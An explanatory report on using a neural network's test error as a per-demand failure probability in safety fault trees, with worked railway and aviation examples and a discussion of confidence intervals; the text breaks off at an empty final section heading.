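# Using held-out test error as the failure probability of a neural network in a fault tree

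## What does a fault tree need to know about a neural network?

A fault tree is a diagram that shows how component failures can lead to an unwanted outcome, such as a train striking a car. Engineers use fault trees to find dangerous combinations of failures and, once every failure has a probability, to calculate how likely the outcome is. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) traces the method to the analysis of a missile launch control system in 1961. Nuclear and aviation engineers now regularly use it in safety assessments.

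Some of the components are now neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such a network may have to detect a car on the rails or a sign beside a taxiway in camera images. The analyst then needs a failure probability for the network as well. The network's test error, the share of labelled examples kept out of training that it gets wrong, is nearly always available, and an analyst may enter it in the fault tree as the failure probability. Whether it is suitable depends on how the tree uses its probabilities and on what the test measured.

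### Events and gates

An analyst builds a fault tree from the top down, starting with an unwanted outcome called the top event. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission manual, suggests top events as different as an airliner crash, a reactor's spray system failing to spray on demand, and a car not starting when the driver turns the key. The analyst asks what could directly cause the top event, then what could cause those causes, and stops at failures for which data exist. These failures are called basic events, and they include human errors, such as a worker forgetting to reopen a valve after a test. The tree covers only the credible causes of its top event, so it doesn't model everything that can go wrong.

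Vesely and colleagues also insist that the description of an event state both what goes wrong and when. An event should therefore be described as "detector reports a clear crossing while a car stands on it" rather than "detector fails", and the probability assigned to it must be the probability of the event as described.

Gates join the events. An AND gate passes a failure upward only if all the events below it occur, and for two events A and B its formula is

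P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If A and B are independent, so that the occurrence of one leaves the chance of the other unchanged, the second factor is simply P(B), and the analyst multiplies the two probabilities. An OR gate passes a failure upward if at least one of the events below it occurs:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Analysts often drop the last term and add the probabilities, which never gives too low a result. For independent events with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, the exact answer is 0.0298 and the sum is 0.03, so the error is small.

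Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate gives too low a result if the failures tend to occur together. Suppose two safeguards each fail with probability 0.01. Multiplying gives a probability of 0.0001 that both fail. But if the second safeguard fails whenever the first does, the true probability is 0.01, a hundred times higher. Vesely and colleagues warn repeatedly that, for this reason, results may be far too low for trees in which no single failure can cause the top event.

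A large tree can contain the same event in several branches, and the analyst simplifies it with the rules of logic until only its minimal cut sets remain. A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together suffice for the top event, but no longer suffice if any one of them is removed. Vesely and colleagues illustrate this with a reactor's water supply that consists of one valve and two pumps in parallel. The reactor gets no water if the valve sticks shut or both pumps fail, so the valve failure is one minimal cut set and the two pump failures together are the other. If the valve fails with probability 0.001 and each pump fails independently with probability 0.01, the top event has a probability of about 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0011. Doubling one pump's failure probability would raise this only to about 0.0012, while doubling the valve's would raise it to about 0.0021. So how accurate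 a component's failure probability has to be depends on where the component sits in the tree.

### Per hour or per demand

Reliability data come in two forms, and a neural network fits only one of them comfortably.

A component that corrodes, clogs or wears out has a failure rate per hour. If the rate λ stays constant, the probability of a failure within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when the result is below about 0.1. The probability rises with exposure time, so a pipe is more likely to leak the longer it stays in the ground.

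Other components have a fixed probability p of failing on each demand, which is an occasion when the component must give the right output for the system to stay safe. Over n independent demands, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or roughly n × p while that product is small. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely et al.) includes a table of representative figures, which lists an emergency diesel generator's probability of failing to start as about 0.03 per demand, with a range from 0.01 to 0.1. Ranges this wide are typical, and the handbook states explicitly that its figures should be trusted only to the right order of magnitude.

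They recommend the per-demand form for failures that are inherent in the component rather than caused by time spent exposed to its surroundings, and they note that analysts had applied it to relatively few components. A network that is no longer being trained looks like a good candidate, because sitting idle for an hour does not change it. Its camera may get dirty and its computer may break down, but those are separate basic events.

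Jahanian points out that an event with a fixed probability has no frequency of its own. In his worked example, a logic controller with a fixed failure probability of 0.00056 contributes a frequency of zero. To calculate accidents per year, another event in the same cut set must supply the frequency. His formula for the frequency of a cut set is based on the combination being complete when its last event happens while all the others already hold. If one event occurs w times a year and two others have fixed probabilities q₁ and q₂, the formula reduces to w × q₁ × q₂.

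IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, calls the per-demand number the "probability of dangerous failure on demand." *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) adopts this term, which means the probability that a safety system cannot perform its function when needed. According to *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), standards use a probability of failure on demand for systems such as those that protect nuclear power plants. This report uses the plainer term "failure probability per demand."

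### How developers count a network's errors

A network that classifies images is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an image and outputs a label, usually with a confidence score between 0 and 1, which is different from the test error. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network's labels match, as closely as possible, the labels that people gave to a set of example images, called the training set.

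Good results on the training set are weak evidence that a network will do well on new images, because it can fit peculiarities of the training images. Developers therefore keep two more sets of images. They use the validation set to compare versions of the network and to decide when to stop training. This makes validation results less reliable, because the best of fifty versions tends to be one that was lucky on that set. Developers keep the test set aside until the end. The network's accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly, and its test error is one minus the accuracy.

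A detector with only two possible answers can make two types of error. It can miss a hazard that is present, or raise a false alarm when there is none.

In this example, a camera looks down on the rails at a level crossing, where a road runs across a railway. A neural network labels each image "clear" or "blocked". Before installation, the developers test the network on 10,000 images that people have labelled. The example and all its numbers are invented.

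| | Network answers "clear" | Network answers "blocked" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing is clear | 8,850 | 150 (false alarms) | 9,000 |
| Crossing is blocked | 50 (misses) | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 blocked images, 800 show the crossing by day and 200 by night. The network misses 16 of the daytime obstructions and 34 of the night-time ones. It makes 200 errors across all 10,000 images, so its test error is 0.02.

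That single figure is the probability of a false positive plus the probability of a false negative. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers a classifier with two possible labels, where each classification is a success, a false positive (here a false alarm) or a false negative (here a miss), and the last two count as failures. At the crossing, the test estimates are 0.015 for false alarms and 0.005 for misses per classification. Safety engineers also use the miss rate, which is the number of misses divided by only the cases in which the hazard is present.

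### Where the chance comes from

A fault tree uses probabilities, and a trained network at first seems to have none. Its weights are fixed, so it gives the same image the same label every time, and that label is either always right or always wrong. A diesel generator, by contrast, may start one day and fail to start the next.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a study from NASA's Ames Research Center, answers that the chance lies in which input arrives. A pupil who has memorised a few wrong answers will give them every time, and still nobody can say before the examination whether one of those questions will come up. If some inputs turn up more often than others, then right and wrong outputs turn up with definite frequencies too, and the network has a failure probability although nothing inside it is random. (Whether safety engineers should accept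 such a probability for software is a matter of dispute.)

The probability distribution of the inputs that a component receives in use is its operational profile. The term comes from software engineering. The National Academies, in a chapter on statistical software testing, describe the population that a tester has to represent as all possible scenarios of use, each with its proper frequency, the rare and exceptional ones included. Write P(x) for the probability that input x is the next to arrive, and let e(x) be 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The failure probability per demand is then

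p = Σ P(x) × e(x),

where the sum runs over all the inputs that can occur on a demand. In words: go through every possible input, note how likely it is in use, and add up those likelihoods for the inputs on which the network errs. Pai defines the failure probability of a learned model in this way. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, have the same quantity with an integral in place of the sum, because they treat images as points in a continuous space. They call it the probability of misclassification per random input and present it as the natural extension of the older probability of failure on demand. Both works also read it as a long-run frequency, the share of wrong outputs in an endless series of inputs that arrive according to the profile.

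Suppose a network reads speed signs from the cab of a train. Of the signs the train passes, 90 per cent show 30, 9 per cent show 50 and 1 per cent show 80. The network always reads the first two kinds correctly and always gets the third wrong. Its failure probability per demand is 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. On a line where 5 per cent of the signs show 80, the same network would have a failure probability of 0.05.

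This kind of failure probability therefore depends on where and how the network is used. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* treats this dependence as a central insight of software reliability engineering: the same program can be much more reliable for one group of users than for another. A steel valve's failure rate also varies with its surroundings, but an analyst can often look up a usable figure for valves in general, whereas no such figure could exist for image classifiers in general.

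### When test error estimates that probability

Nobody can compute the sum for a real camera, because there are far too many possible images and nobody has recorded their probabilities or correct labels. The test set provides an estimate of the sum instead.

Suppose the developers draw each test image at random from the operational profile and know its correct label. By the definition above, the network then errs on each image with probability p, so the expected share of errors in the whole test is also p. Pai proves the corresponding statement in terms of the generalisation error, which in machine learning is the average penalty that a network incurs on fresh inputs. If the penalty is one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one, the generalisation error of a two-way classifier is its failure probability. Its true value is unknown, so developers use the test error as an estimate, provided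 that the test data come from a representative distribution.

If that condition is not met, the test error can be far from the failure rate in use. Suppose the developers of the speed-sign network had tested it on 1,000 pictures of each of the three signs. It would have got all the 80s wrong and everything else right, for a test error of one third, yet in use on the first line it fails once in a hundred signs. The arithmetic is correct, and the test may even be a better way to examine the network's abilities, since it reveals the failure on 80s at once. But its error is the failure rate for a line on which the three signs are equally common. This mismatch makes the network look worse than it is in use, whereas a test set with no 80s would have given it a perfect score.

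The labels matter just as much. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* separates the operational profile, which gives how often each demand occurs, from the "oracle", the means of telling right outputs from wrong ones. In an image test the oracle is usually a person who looked at the picture. If that person missed a cyclist in the shadows, the test records a success when the network also misses the cyclist and a false alarm when the network detects the cyclist. At a test error of 0.02, wrong labels on one image in a hundred could account for half of the recorded errors, or could hide additional errors equal to half the number recorded.

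Even with perfect sampling and labels, the test error is an estimate, and a second test set of the same size would give a slightly different figure. The sampling and labelling determine which quantity the test error estimates.

### The crossing in a fault tree

Published fault trees already include neural network errors as basic events. In Pai's example, an aircraft braking system uses a network to detect "no entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. The tree lists the network's failure to confirm a sign alongside random hardware failures and gives it a budget of 0.0002 per taxi operation. Dong and colleagues, whose work includes underwater robots, list misclassifications and propeller failures as typical basic events.

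At the invented crossing, the top event is a collision between a train and an obstruction. Something blocks the crossing 12 times a year. The detector should report each obstruction and hold the train at a signal. A signaller who watches the crossing on a screen is the second safeguard, and overlooks an obstruction with probability 0.1. To keep the tree small, we assume that the camera, the signal and the brakes always work. A collision then occurs only if something blocks the crossing, the detector misses it and the signaller overlooks it, so the tree has one AND gate and one minimal cut set.

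| Event | Kind of number | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something blocks the crossing | frequency | 12 per year | given |
| Detector reports "clear" while the crossing is blocked | failure probability per demand | 0.02 | test error |
| Signaller overlooks the obstruction | failure probability per demand | 0.1 | given |

The analyst calculates 12 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.024 accidents a year, or about one every 42 years. This is the expected number of accidents. The probability of at least one accident in a year, from the formula for repeated demands with n = 12 and p = 0.02 × 0.1, is 0.0237, and the difference does not matter in practice.

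Any error in the detector's failure probability carries through in full to the predicted accident frequency. In the reactor's water supply, the valve's contribution swamped a mistake about one pump, but the crossing's tree has no second branch that could do the same. With the other two entries fixed, the predicted accident frequency per year is 1.2 times the failure probability the analyst enters for the detector, so if that entry is too low by a factor of five, the prediction is too. Pai uses the same relation in reverse, starting with the tolerable frequency of the top event and deriving what the network must achieve. A railway that would tolerate one collision at this crossing in 1,000 years would need a failure probability per demand below about 0.0008.

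The 12 and the 0.1 are assumed for the example, but the 0.02 needs examining. It is the share of errors among 10,000 test images, and the analyst has used it as the chance that the detector will miss the next obstruction.

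## Who enters test error into fault trees, and is it legitimate?

The analyst at the invented crossing used a test error as a failure probability in the fault tree. Researchers have published at least four fault trees that include a neural network's errors among the basic events, for a freight train, an aircraft, a car and an underwater robot. Only the car's fault tree uses error rates that the researchers measured in their own test on labelled images. For the others, researchers took the number from the literature, worked backwards from a safety target or estimated it with a separate model. Engineers also disagree about whether a neural network, or any other software, can have a failure probability at all.

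### A freight train with nobody on board

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) examine a camera system that looks for obstacles ahead of a driverless freight train running at up to 120 km/h. The top event is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle on it. They tolerate a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about once in 1,100 years of continuous running, because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

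Their design has six channels, each with its own camera and recognition program, grouped in pairs called modules. In each module, one program is a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, although the authors would also accept two differently trained networks. A module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. The three modules feed a final voter, which brakes the train whenever they disagree. So an obstacle goes unreported only if all six channels miss it or the electronics that compare their outputs fail.

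Gleirscher and colleagues use the fault tree to check that they have not overlooked any failure modes. They calculate the failure probability with a Markov chain, which models sensing, recognition and voting as a series of steps and assigns a probability to each possible transition. Sensor and voter faults matter very little, so a module's failure probability is effectively the product of its two channels' probabilities of missing an obstacle.

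The source of those probabilities is less satisfying. The authors consider estimating them from test error, by running the network on many independent obstacle pictures and dividing the number of misses by the total number of pictures. They reject this because establishing a very small probability would take far too many pictures.

Instead they propose a test based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to own every card in a series. They would sort the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes, then draw images from a large database until every class had appeared. They would keep drawing until a further kind of obstacle, one the network fails to recognise, would almost certainly have appeared.

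The paper doesn't report such a test on an actual network, however. Its calculation uses miss probabilities from 0.02 to 0.1, with 0.04 as the worked example. It supports this range with a review of camera-based obstacle detection on railways and a study of the stability of neural network classifiers, and concludes that neither kind of recognition program currently gets below 0.02. The cited error rates come from other systems tested on other images. Because a network's failure probability depends on its inputs, these rates can indicate a plausible order of magnitude, but they don't measure how often this train's detector fails.

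With a failure probability of 0.04 for each channel, a module misses an obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. The authors assume that an obstacle or a spell of degraded images occurs twice a day. One module alone would then fail 2/24 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.00013 times per hour, or about once in ten months. The paper gives 0.00006 per hour. One occurrence a day would give 0.000067, so the authors may have dropped a factor of two. This doesn't affect the final result, which they calculate with the twice-daily frequency: 2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, roughly 300 times below the target.

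The paper's range for a single module is also odd. It gives 0.0016 to 0.005 for channels between 0.02 and 0.1, whereas simple multiplication gives 0.0004 to 0.01, and 0.0016 belongs to channels at 0.04. Recalculated as plain products, the figures are:

| Chance that one channel misses an obstacle | One module misses it | All three modules miss it | Unreported obstacles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
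| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.04 | 0.0016 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Every row meets the target of 10⁻⁷, even the last, in which each channel misses one obstacle in ten. The conclusion that the train is safe enough therefore depends on multiplying six probabilities together, and hardly at all on how good the network is. The multiplication is correct only if the channels miss obstacles independently.

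### Working backwards from an aircraft's safety target

Pai analyses the fault tree of a system that warns the crew when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The pilots are still supposed to see the sign themselves, so a faulty warning counts as a minor failure, which aviation rules allow about once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai took the example from a 2024 study by Dmitriev and colleagues, who allotted 0.0004 per flight to the network's misses. They assumed two signs on an average flight and so halved the figure, which gave the budget of 0.0002.

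Pai also corrects how the tree by Dmitriev and colleagues classifies a missing warning. They treated it as a loss of the warning function, as if the equipment had broken down. But a warning can be missing even when all the equipment works, because the network failed to recognise the sign. Pai therefore classifies a missing warning as a malfunction, alongside a warning given when there is no sign. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because checking that the equipment is running would never reveal a missed sign.

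Nobody has measured anything up to this point. The 0.0002 is an allowance, and Pai wants to find out what test result would fit within it.

The system confirms a sign if the network detects one in at least six of twelve consecutive images; the six need not be consecutive. The size of this window is based on the aircraft's speed and stopping distance. At 30 knots, or about 15 metres a second, a pilot who takes three seconds to react and then brakes at the assumed maximum needs about 66 metres to stop. The system must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres. The aircraft covers that distance in 1.2 seconds, enough time for twelve images at roughly ten a second.

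A sign goes unconfirmed if the network misses it in seven or more of the twelve images. In a fault tree this is a voting gate, which passes a failure upward when a set number of the events below it occur. If m is the network's miss rate per image and the images are independent, the binomial formula gives

P(sign unconfirmed) = Σ C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to pick i images out of twelve. Each term is the probability of exactly i misses. With m = 0.1, the network misses 1.2 images in an average window, and seven or more misses have a probability of only about 0.00005, a quarter of the budget. At m = 0.124 the budget is used up. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, for which he calculates a test of at least 26,393 independent images.

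Dmitriev and colleagues had allowed a miss rate of 0.19 and required only five detections in twelve. They used the Poisson distribution, an approximation that Pai considers poorly justified here. With the binomial formula, their figures give a probability of about 0.0004 that a sign goes unconfirmed, which is twice Pai's budget. Pai acknowledges that his own requirement is too optimistic because it ignores false alarms and confusions between signs.

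A network that misses a sign in one image out of ten thus appears good enough for a system that is allowed to miss only one sign in 5,000. The same steps work for the invented crossing. A railway that tolerates one collision in 1,000 years needs a failure probability per demand below about 0.0008. If the detector judged each obstruction from one image, its miss rate would have to be below that figure. If it took twelve images and applied Pai's rule, a miss rate of 0.15 would be enough. The rule relaxes the requirement by a factor of nearly 200 because it treats twelve pictures of the same stalled car as independent chances to detect it.

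### A car's tree with measured errors

Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, come closest to what the analyst at the crossing did. Their car brakes automatically when a network detects a vehicle or pedestrian in the camera image. Their two top events are failing to brake for a hazard and braking for no reason. The images are 50,000 frames of city traffic from a driving simulator, with ten levels of added rain.

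In the simplest version the car fails to brake if the network misses the hazard or answers too late. These two events exclude each other, so their probabilities add exactly:

P(no braking) = P(miss) + P(late).

The miss rate comes from running the network on labelled images. The researchers measured how often the network was late by timing it on 1,000 images, using a small computer of the kind built into vehicles and allowing a quarter of a second per image. Larger images reduce misses but cause more late answers because they take longer to process, and beyond a certain size the late answers outweigh the gain. An ordinary test has no time limit, so it would show only the improvement in recognition, and an analyst who entered test error alone would choose the wrong image size.

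The researchers then add an out-of-distribution detector, a second network that flags images unlike those used in training. Here it detects rain heavier than the first network has learned to handle, and the car brakes when either network raises an alarm. A failure to brake now requires both to fail, so an AND gate replaces the single channel. But every flag raised on an empty road causes a needless stop.

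To compare designs, Yuhas and Easwaran multiply the probability of each top event by a severity, three for failing to brake and one for braking without cause, and add the results. The best design with one network scores 0.634 and the best with two scores 0.210. They describe this in the abstract as a risk reduction of 42.3 per cent, but 0.423 is the difference between the two scores, and the relative reduction is two thirds.

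The miss rate is the number of misses divided by all images, including those of empty road. It corresponds to the 0.005 at the crossing, and it would fall if the simulator produced more empty streets, even if the network did not improve. The reported scores are also the lowest found in a search over image sizes and alarm thresholds, so they are probably somewhat too low by chance. More fundamentally, Yuhas and Easwaran note that their risk figures are valid only if the data contain the same mix of rare situations that the car will meet in use, and they doubt that anyone can guarantee this for data from real roads.

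In their work on underwater robots, Dong and colleagues break a safety target for the whole vehicle down into requirements for its parts, as Pai does, but they also estimate a trained network's misclassification probability from data. Their estimate combines information about the inputs expected in use with evidence on how the network handles small changes to an image, rather than relying on the plain test error. Pai calls their approach bottom-up, because it starts from the component, and his own top-down. A complete assessment would need both, since a requirement is of little use until somebody can show that a particular network meets it.

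### Can a design fault have a probability?

Many engineers would object to all four trees, whatever numbers they contain. A valve that worked yesterday may stick today because it has corroded, but a program that gives a wrong answer was designed wrongly, and it will give the same wrong answer whenever the same circumstances return. Engineers call such failures systematic. On this view, the right response to a design fault is to find and remove it, and estimating its frequency is a distraction.

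In civil aviation, as Pai explains, safety engineers give hardware a numerical target for its failure probability. They set no such target for software but prescribe how rigorously its makers must develop and check it, with stricter requirements where a failure could do more harm.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue in detail against failure rates for software. They say that statistical models often treat a program's runs as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same probability of success each time. They accept that a run either succeeds or fails but deny that the probability of success stays the same.

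One of their examples is a program that adds one to a counter on every run and fails when the counter overflows, after 65,535 successful runs. Another program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. In both cases, a long record without failures is no evidence of whether the next run will succeed. They add that any such record applies only to the same version of the software, running on the same hardware with the same pattern of use.

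The opposing argument is that software does fail systematically, but the randomness comes from its inputs, as Pai argues for networks. Daniels and Tudor quote this argument from a 2016 paper by Ladkin and Littlewood. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that Daniels and Tudor's examples don't satisfy the conditions for a Bernoulli process. A program with a counter carries its count over from earlier runs, so its runs are not independent and the model doesn't apply to it.

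The argument resumed in 2024 on the System Safety mailing list, a forum for specialists. Jones (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, objected to the Bernoulli model, saying that a fault appears only when certain inputs trigger a mistake in the code, and that several sets of inputs can trigger the same mistake. A week later, Ladkin (2024) maintained in the same thread that if software has no memory and acts on demand, its failures are a Bernoulli process.

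Jones's description of how faults arise seems right, but it does not rule out assigning a failure probability. The failure probability per demand is a sum over inputs, and it can include any number of input sets that trigger a fault. The sum requires each input to have a definite probability of arriving. The disagreement is therefore about whether inputs arrive with stable frequencies, and whether anyone knows those frequencies well enough.

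Standards are divided in the same way. According to Daniels and Tudor, IEC 61508 accepts statistical evaluation of software, while DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, warns against treating software like hardware with a failure rate. Gleirscher and colleagues found that EN 50129, a railway standard, recognises redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, and they used ANSI/UL 4600, a newer American standard for autonomous products, to make their case.

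### How the dispute changes for a trained network

The example of the counter does not apply to the fixed-weight networks that Pai considers, because information flows in one direction, from image to label, and nothing remains from the previous image. Pai relies on this when he treats the network's errors as random. The twelve-image rule adds a short memory outside the network, but an analyst can account for it by counting a whole approach to a sign as one demand.

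The leap day example is harder to dismiss. A camera installed over a crossing in March may work for eight months before the first snow. Snow is an ordinary input with a definite frequency over the year, but it comes in one long spell, so the record from spring to autumn would look as reassuring as the 35,040 hours did. A failure probability for the network therefore makes sense only together with a period and a place over which the mix of inputs is reasonably stable. Pai similarly treats the miss rate as constant only as long as the distribution of inputs doesn't drift.

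Rigorous development, the proposed alternative, also looks weaker for networks than for ordinary programs. A programmer who finds the leap-day fault can correct the line responsible, but no single line is responsible for any of the 200 errors the invented crossing network made in its test. Its developers can retrain it on more pictures, but they'd get a different network with its own errors. Careful development is still necessary and should reduce the errors, but nobody can promise that it will remove them.

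The railway and aircraft trees both take the traditional view of program code and the statistical view of the network. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that conventional software developed to the strictest level contains no remaining dangerous faults, and they give it no probability. They consider some remaining probability of error unavoidable for the trained network. Pai likewise follows aviation practice and leaves programming errors in the brake controller out of his tree, but he includes the network's failure to confirm a sign. He acknowledges that including this failure departs from convention.

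Aviation had not settled whether to accept this practice when Pai (2023) raised the question on the System Safety mailing list in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*. Two standards committees were jointly writing guidance for learned components in aircraft, and he reported that their discussion was divided in the same way as earlier ones about ordinary software. A draft paper from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, accepted failure rates for learned models, which Pai thought contradicted the agency's position that software has none. He asked for opinions and arguments, but the list's *August 2023 Archives by date* (2023) show no reply under his subject line that month.

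Even defenders of software statistics have not broadly endorsed applying them to neural networks. Ladkin (2024), one of these defenders, writes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that how to verify and validate subsystems based on machine learning in safety-critical uses is an open question. The two views are consistent, because a component can have a failure probability that nobody has a trustworthy way to determine.

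### What Pai's theorem proves

By 2025 Pai had his own answer to the question he had asked on the list. It is based on his theorem that, under zero-one loss, a binary classifier's generalisation error equals its failure probability. Zero-one loss counts a wrong answer as one and a right answer as zero.

The proof takes a few lines. Let P(x, y) be the probability that input x arrives and that y is its correct label, and let e(x) mark the network's errors with a 1, as before. The generalisation error is then

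R = Σ P(x, y) × e(x), summed over all inputs and labels.

Because e(x) is the same whatever label stands beside it in the sum, the labels can be added up first. For each input, the probabilities P(x, y) add up to P(x), the probability that the input arrives at all. What remains is

R = Σ P(x) × e(x),

and this is the definition of the failure probability per demand. The step relies on each input having one correct answer. An image so dark that two careful people would label it differently doesn't fit the scheme without further agreement on what counts as an error.

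If every image contains a sign, the only possible error is a miss, so the failure probability is the miss rate. This is how Pai gets from the aircraft's safety target to a figure that developers can check in a test. If the detector is also given images without signs, the same theorem gives the probability of an error that is either a miss or a false detection.

The algebra shows that machine-learning engineers try to estimate the same quantity that reliability engineers want. This is useful because the two groups have different names for it and seldom read each other's work. But Daniels and Tudor could accept every line of the algebra, because the dispute is about P(x), which the theorem takes as given.

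Pai uses a binomial model to specify requirements, but he states that it can't be used to verify that a finished system meets them. The model assumes that images are independent, and consecutive images from a moving aircraft are not. He considers this assumption acceptable for setting a requirement, arguing that random errors lie between the best case, a network that always recognises the sign, and the worst, one that always misses it.

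That argument is weaker than it looks if a developer checks only the miss rate per image. Suppose a network misses all twelve images on one approach in ten and none on the other nine. Its miss rate per image is 0.1, exactly as required, yet it fails to confirm one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate of 0.0002. Pai's conditions would rule out this network, because he also requires developers to test the complete component against the 0.0002, on sequences of images that are related to one another as they are in use. To do that, the developers would have to replay whole approaches to signs and count how many ended without a confirmation.

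## How precisely can a test set measure an error rate?

Replaying whole approaches to a sign and counting the failures gives only an estimate of the failure probability. Suppose the developers of the hypothetical crossing detector draw their test images independently from the same distribution the camera will encounter in use, and label them all correctly. The only uncertainty left comes from which images they happened to draw. Even then, a test of realistic size can't establish the very low failure probabilities that many safety targets require.

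### The range around a count

If a network errs with probability p on each image, the number of errors in n independent images follows the binomial distribution, which Pai used for his twelve images of a sign. Testers who observe k errors can estimate p with a standard method, the exact or Clopper-Pearson interval. It contains every value of p for which k errors would not be too improbable. The upper end of a 95 per cent interval is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer errors is 0.025, and the lower end is the value at which the probability of k or more errors is 0.025. If testers repeated the test many times, at least 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true error rate.

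The invented test at the crossing gives these results:

| What the testers count | Errors | Images | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 200 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.017 to 0.023 |
| Missed obstructions | 50 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.037 to 0.065 |
| Missed obstructions at night | 34 | 200 | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.23 |

With the analyst's original entry of 0.02, the fault tree predicted 0.024 accidents a year. The first interval turns that into a range from 0.021 to 0.028. The interval for missed obstructions gives a range entirely above that one, because the test error and the miss rate are different quantities. A large sample makes the estimate of the test error more precise but doesn't correct for this difference.

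When errors are rare, the precision of the estimated error rate depends mainly on k, the number of errors found, and very little on the number of images tested. The standard error, as a fraction of the estimate, is about 1/√k, or 7 per cent for 200 errors and 14 per cent for 50. Halving it takes four times as many errors, which requires about four times as many images.

The failure probability of a good component is therefore hard to measure precisely. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* uses an illustrative log of a car's safety monitor with 50,000 classifications, two false alarms and two misses. The exact confidence interval for the probability of a miss per classification runs from about 0.000005 to 0.00014, so the upper end is about 30 times the lower.

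### When the test finds no errors

A test without a single error gives an estimate of zero, which nobody should enter in a fault tree. The upper end of the interval is still informative, and it has a simple formula. The probability of no errors in n images is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n error-free trials, one can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 3/n. (The confidence here is one-sided, since there is no lower end to worry about.)

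Testers therefore need about 30 million independent samples without an error to support a bound of 10⁻⁷. The railway's target for the crossing, a failure probability per demand below about 0.00083, is less strict but still requires 3,600 obstructions without a miss. At 12 obstructions a year, collecting them at the crossing would take 300 years. One miss would raise the requirement to about 5,700 obstructions.

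Such a test also rejects many good detectors. A detector with half the miss rate the railway allows would detect all 3,600 obstructions only 22 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, a detector would need a miss rate about 28 times lower than the railway allows.

The same arithmetic partly supports Gleirscher and colleagues, who rejected a plain count of errors for the driverless freight train. If the train meets an obstacle twice a day, their target of 10⁻⁷ per hour is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per obstacle, and testers would need 2.5 million obstacles without an error to support it for the whole system. But the calculation uses a much larger miss probability, 0.04, for a single channel. A test with 40 misses in 1,000 pictures would place it between 0.029 and 0.054.

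Their proposed coupon-collector test has the same problem. If an unrecognised kind of obstacle makes up a share q of the database, the probability that it does not appear in n draws is (1 − q)^n, the same expression that gives the rule of three. A 95% chance of finding a kind that makes up a millionth of the pictures still requires about three million draws.

### Why Pai's test needs 26,393 images

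Pai reaches his sample size for the aircraft's sign detector by another route, Hoeffding's inequality. It limits the probability that a measured error rate differs from the true one by more than a tolerance ε:

P(difference greater than ε) ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²).

If δ is the largest acceptable value for this probability, solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Pai sets δ at 0.001 and the tolerance at 0.012, half the gap between the 0.1 miss rate he requires and the 0.124 that would use up the safety budget. The formula gives 7.60 / 0.000288, or 26,393 images, rounded up. A network that meets the requirement on a test set of that size has a true miss rate of at most 0.112, except with a probability of at most 0.001.

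Pai calls this figure a pessimistic worst case because the inequality holds for any bounded quantity, whatever its distribution. It does not account for the smaller variation in error counts when errors are uncommon. The variance of a single trial is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a network that errs half the time and 0.09 for one that errs a tenth of the time. Pai suggests the normal approximation to the binomial as an alternative, which does account for this difference. With a miss rate near 0.1 and the same tolerance and δ, it gives about 6,800 images, roughly a quarter of the earlier figure.

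The difference grows as errors get rarer. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring an error rate to within 10⁻⁷ with 95 per cent confidence would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ images, compared with 30 million by the rule of three if no errors occur. The exact interval is therefore the better choice for bounding a small failure probability.

Both methods require independent images, and a video of one stalled car provides far fewer independent images than it has frames.

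### What testing can't demonstrate

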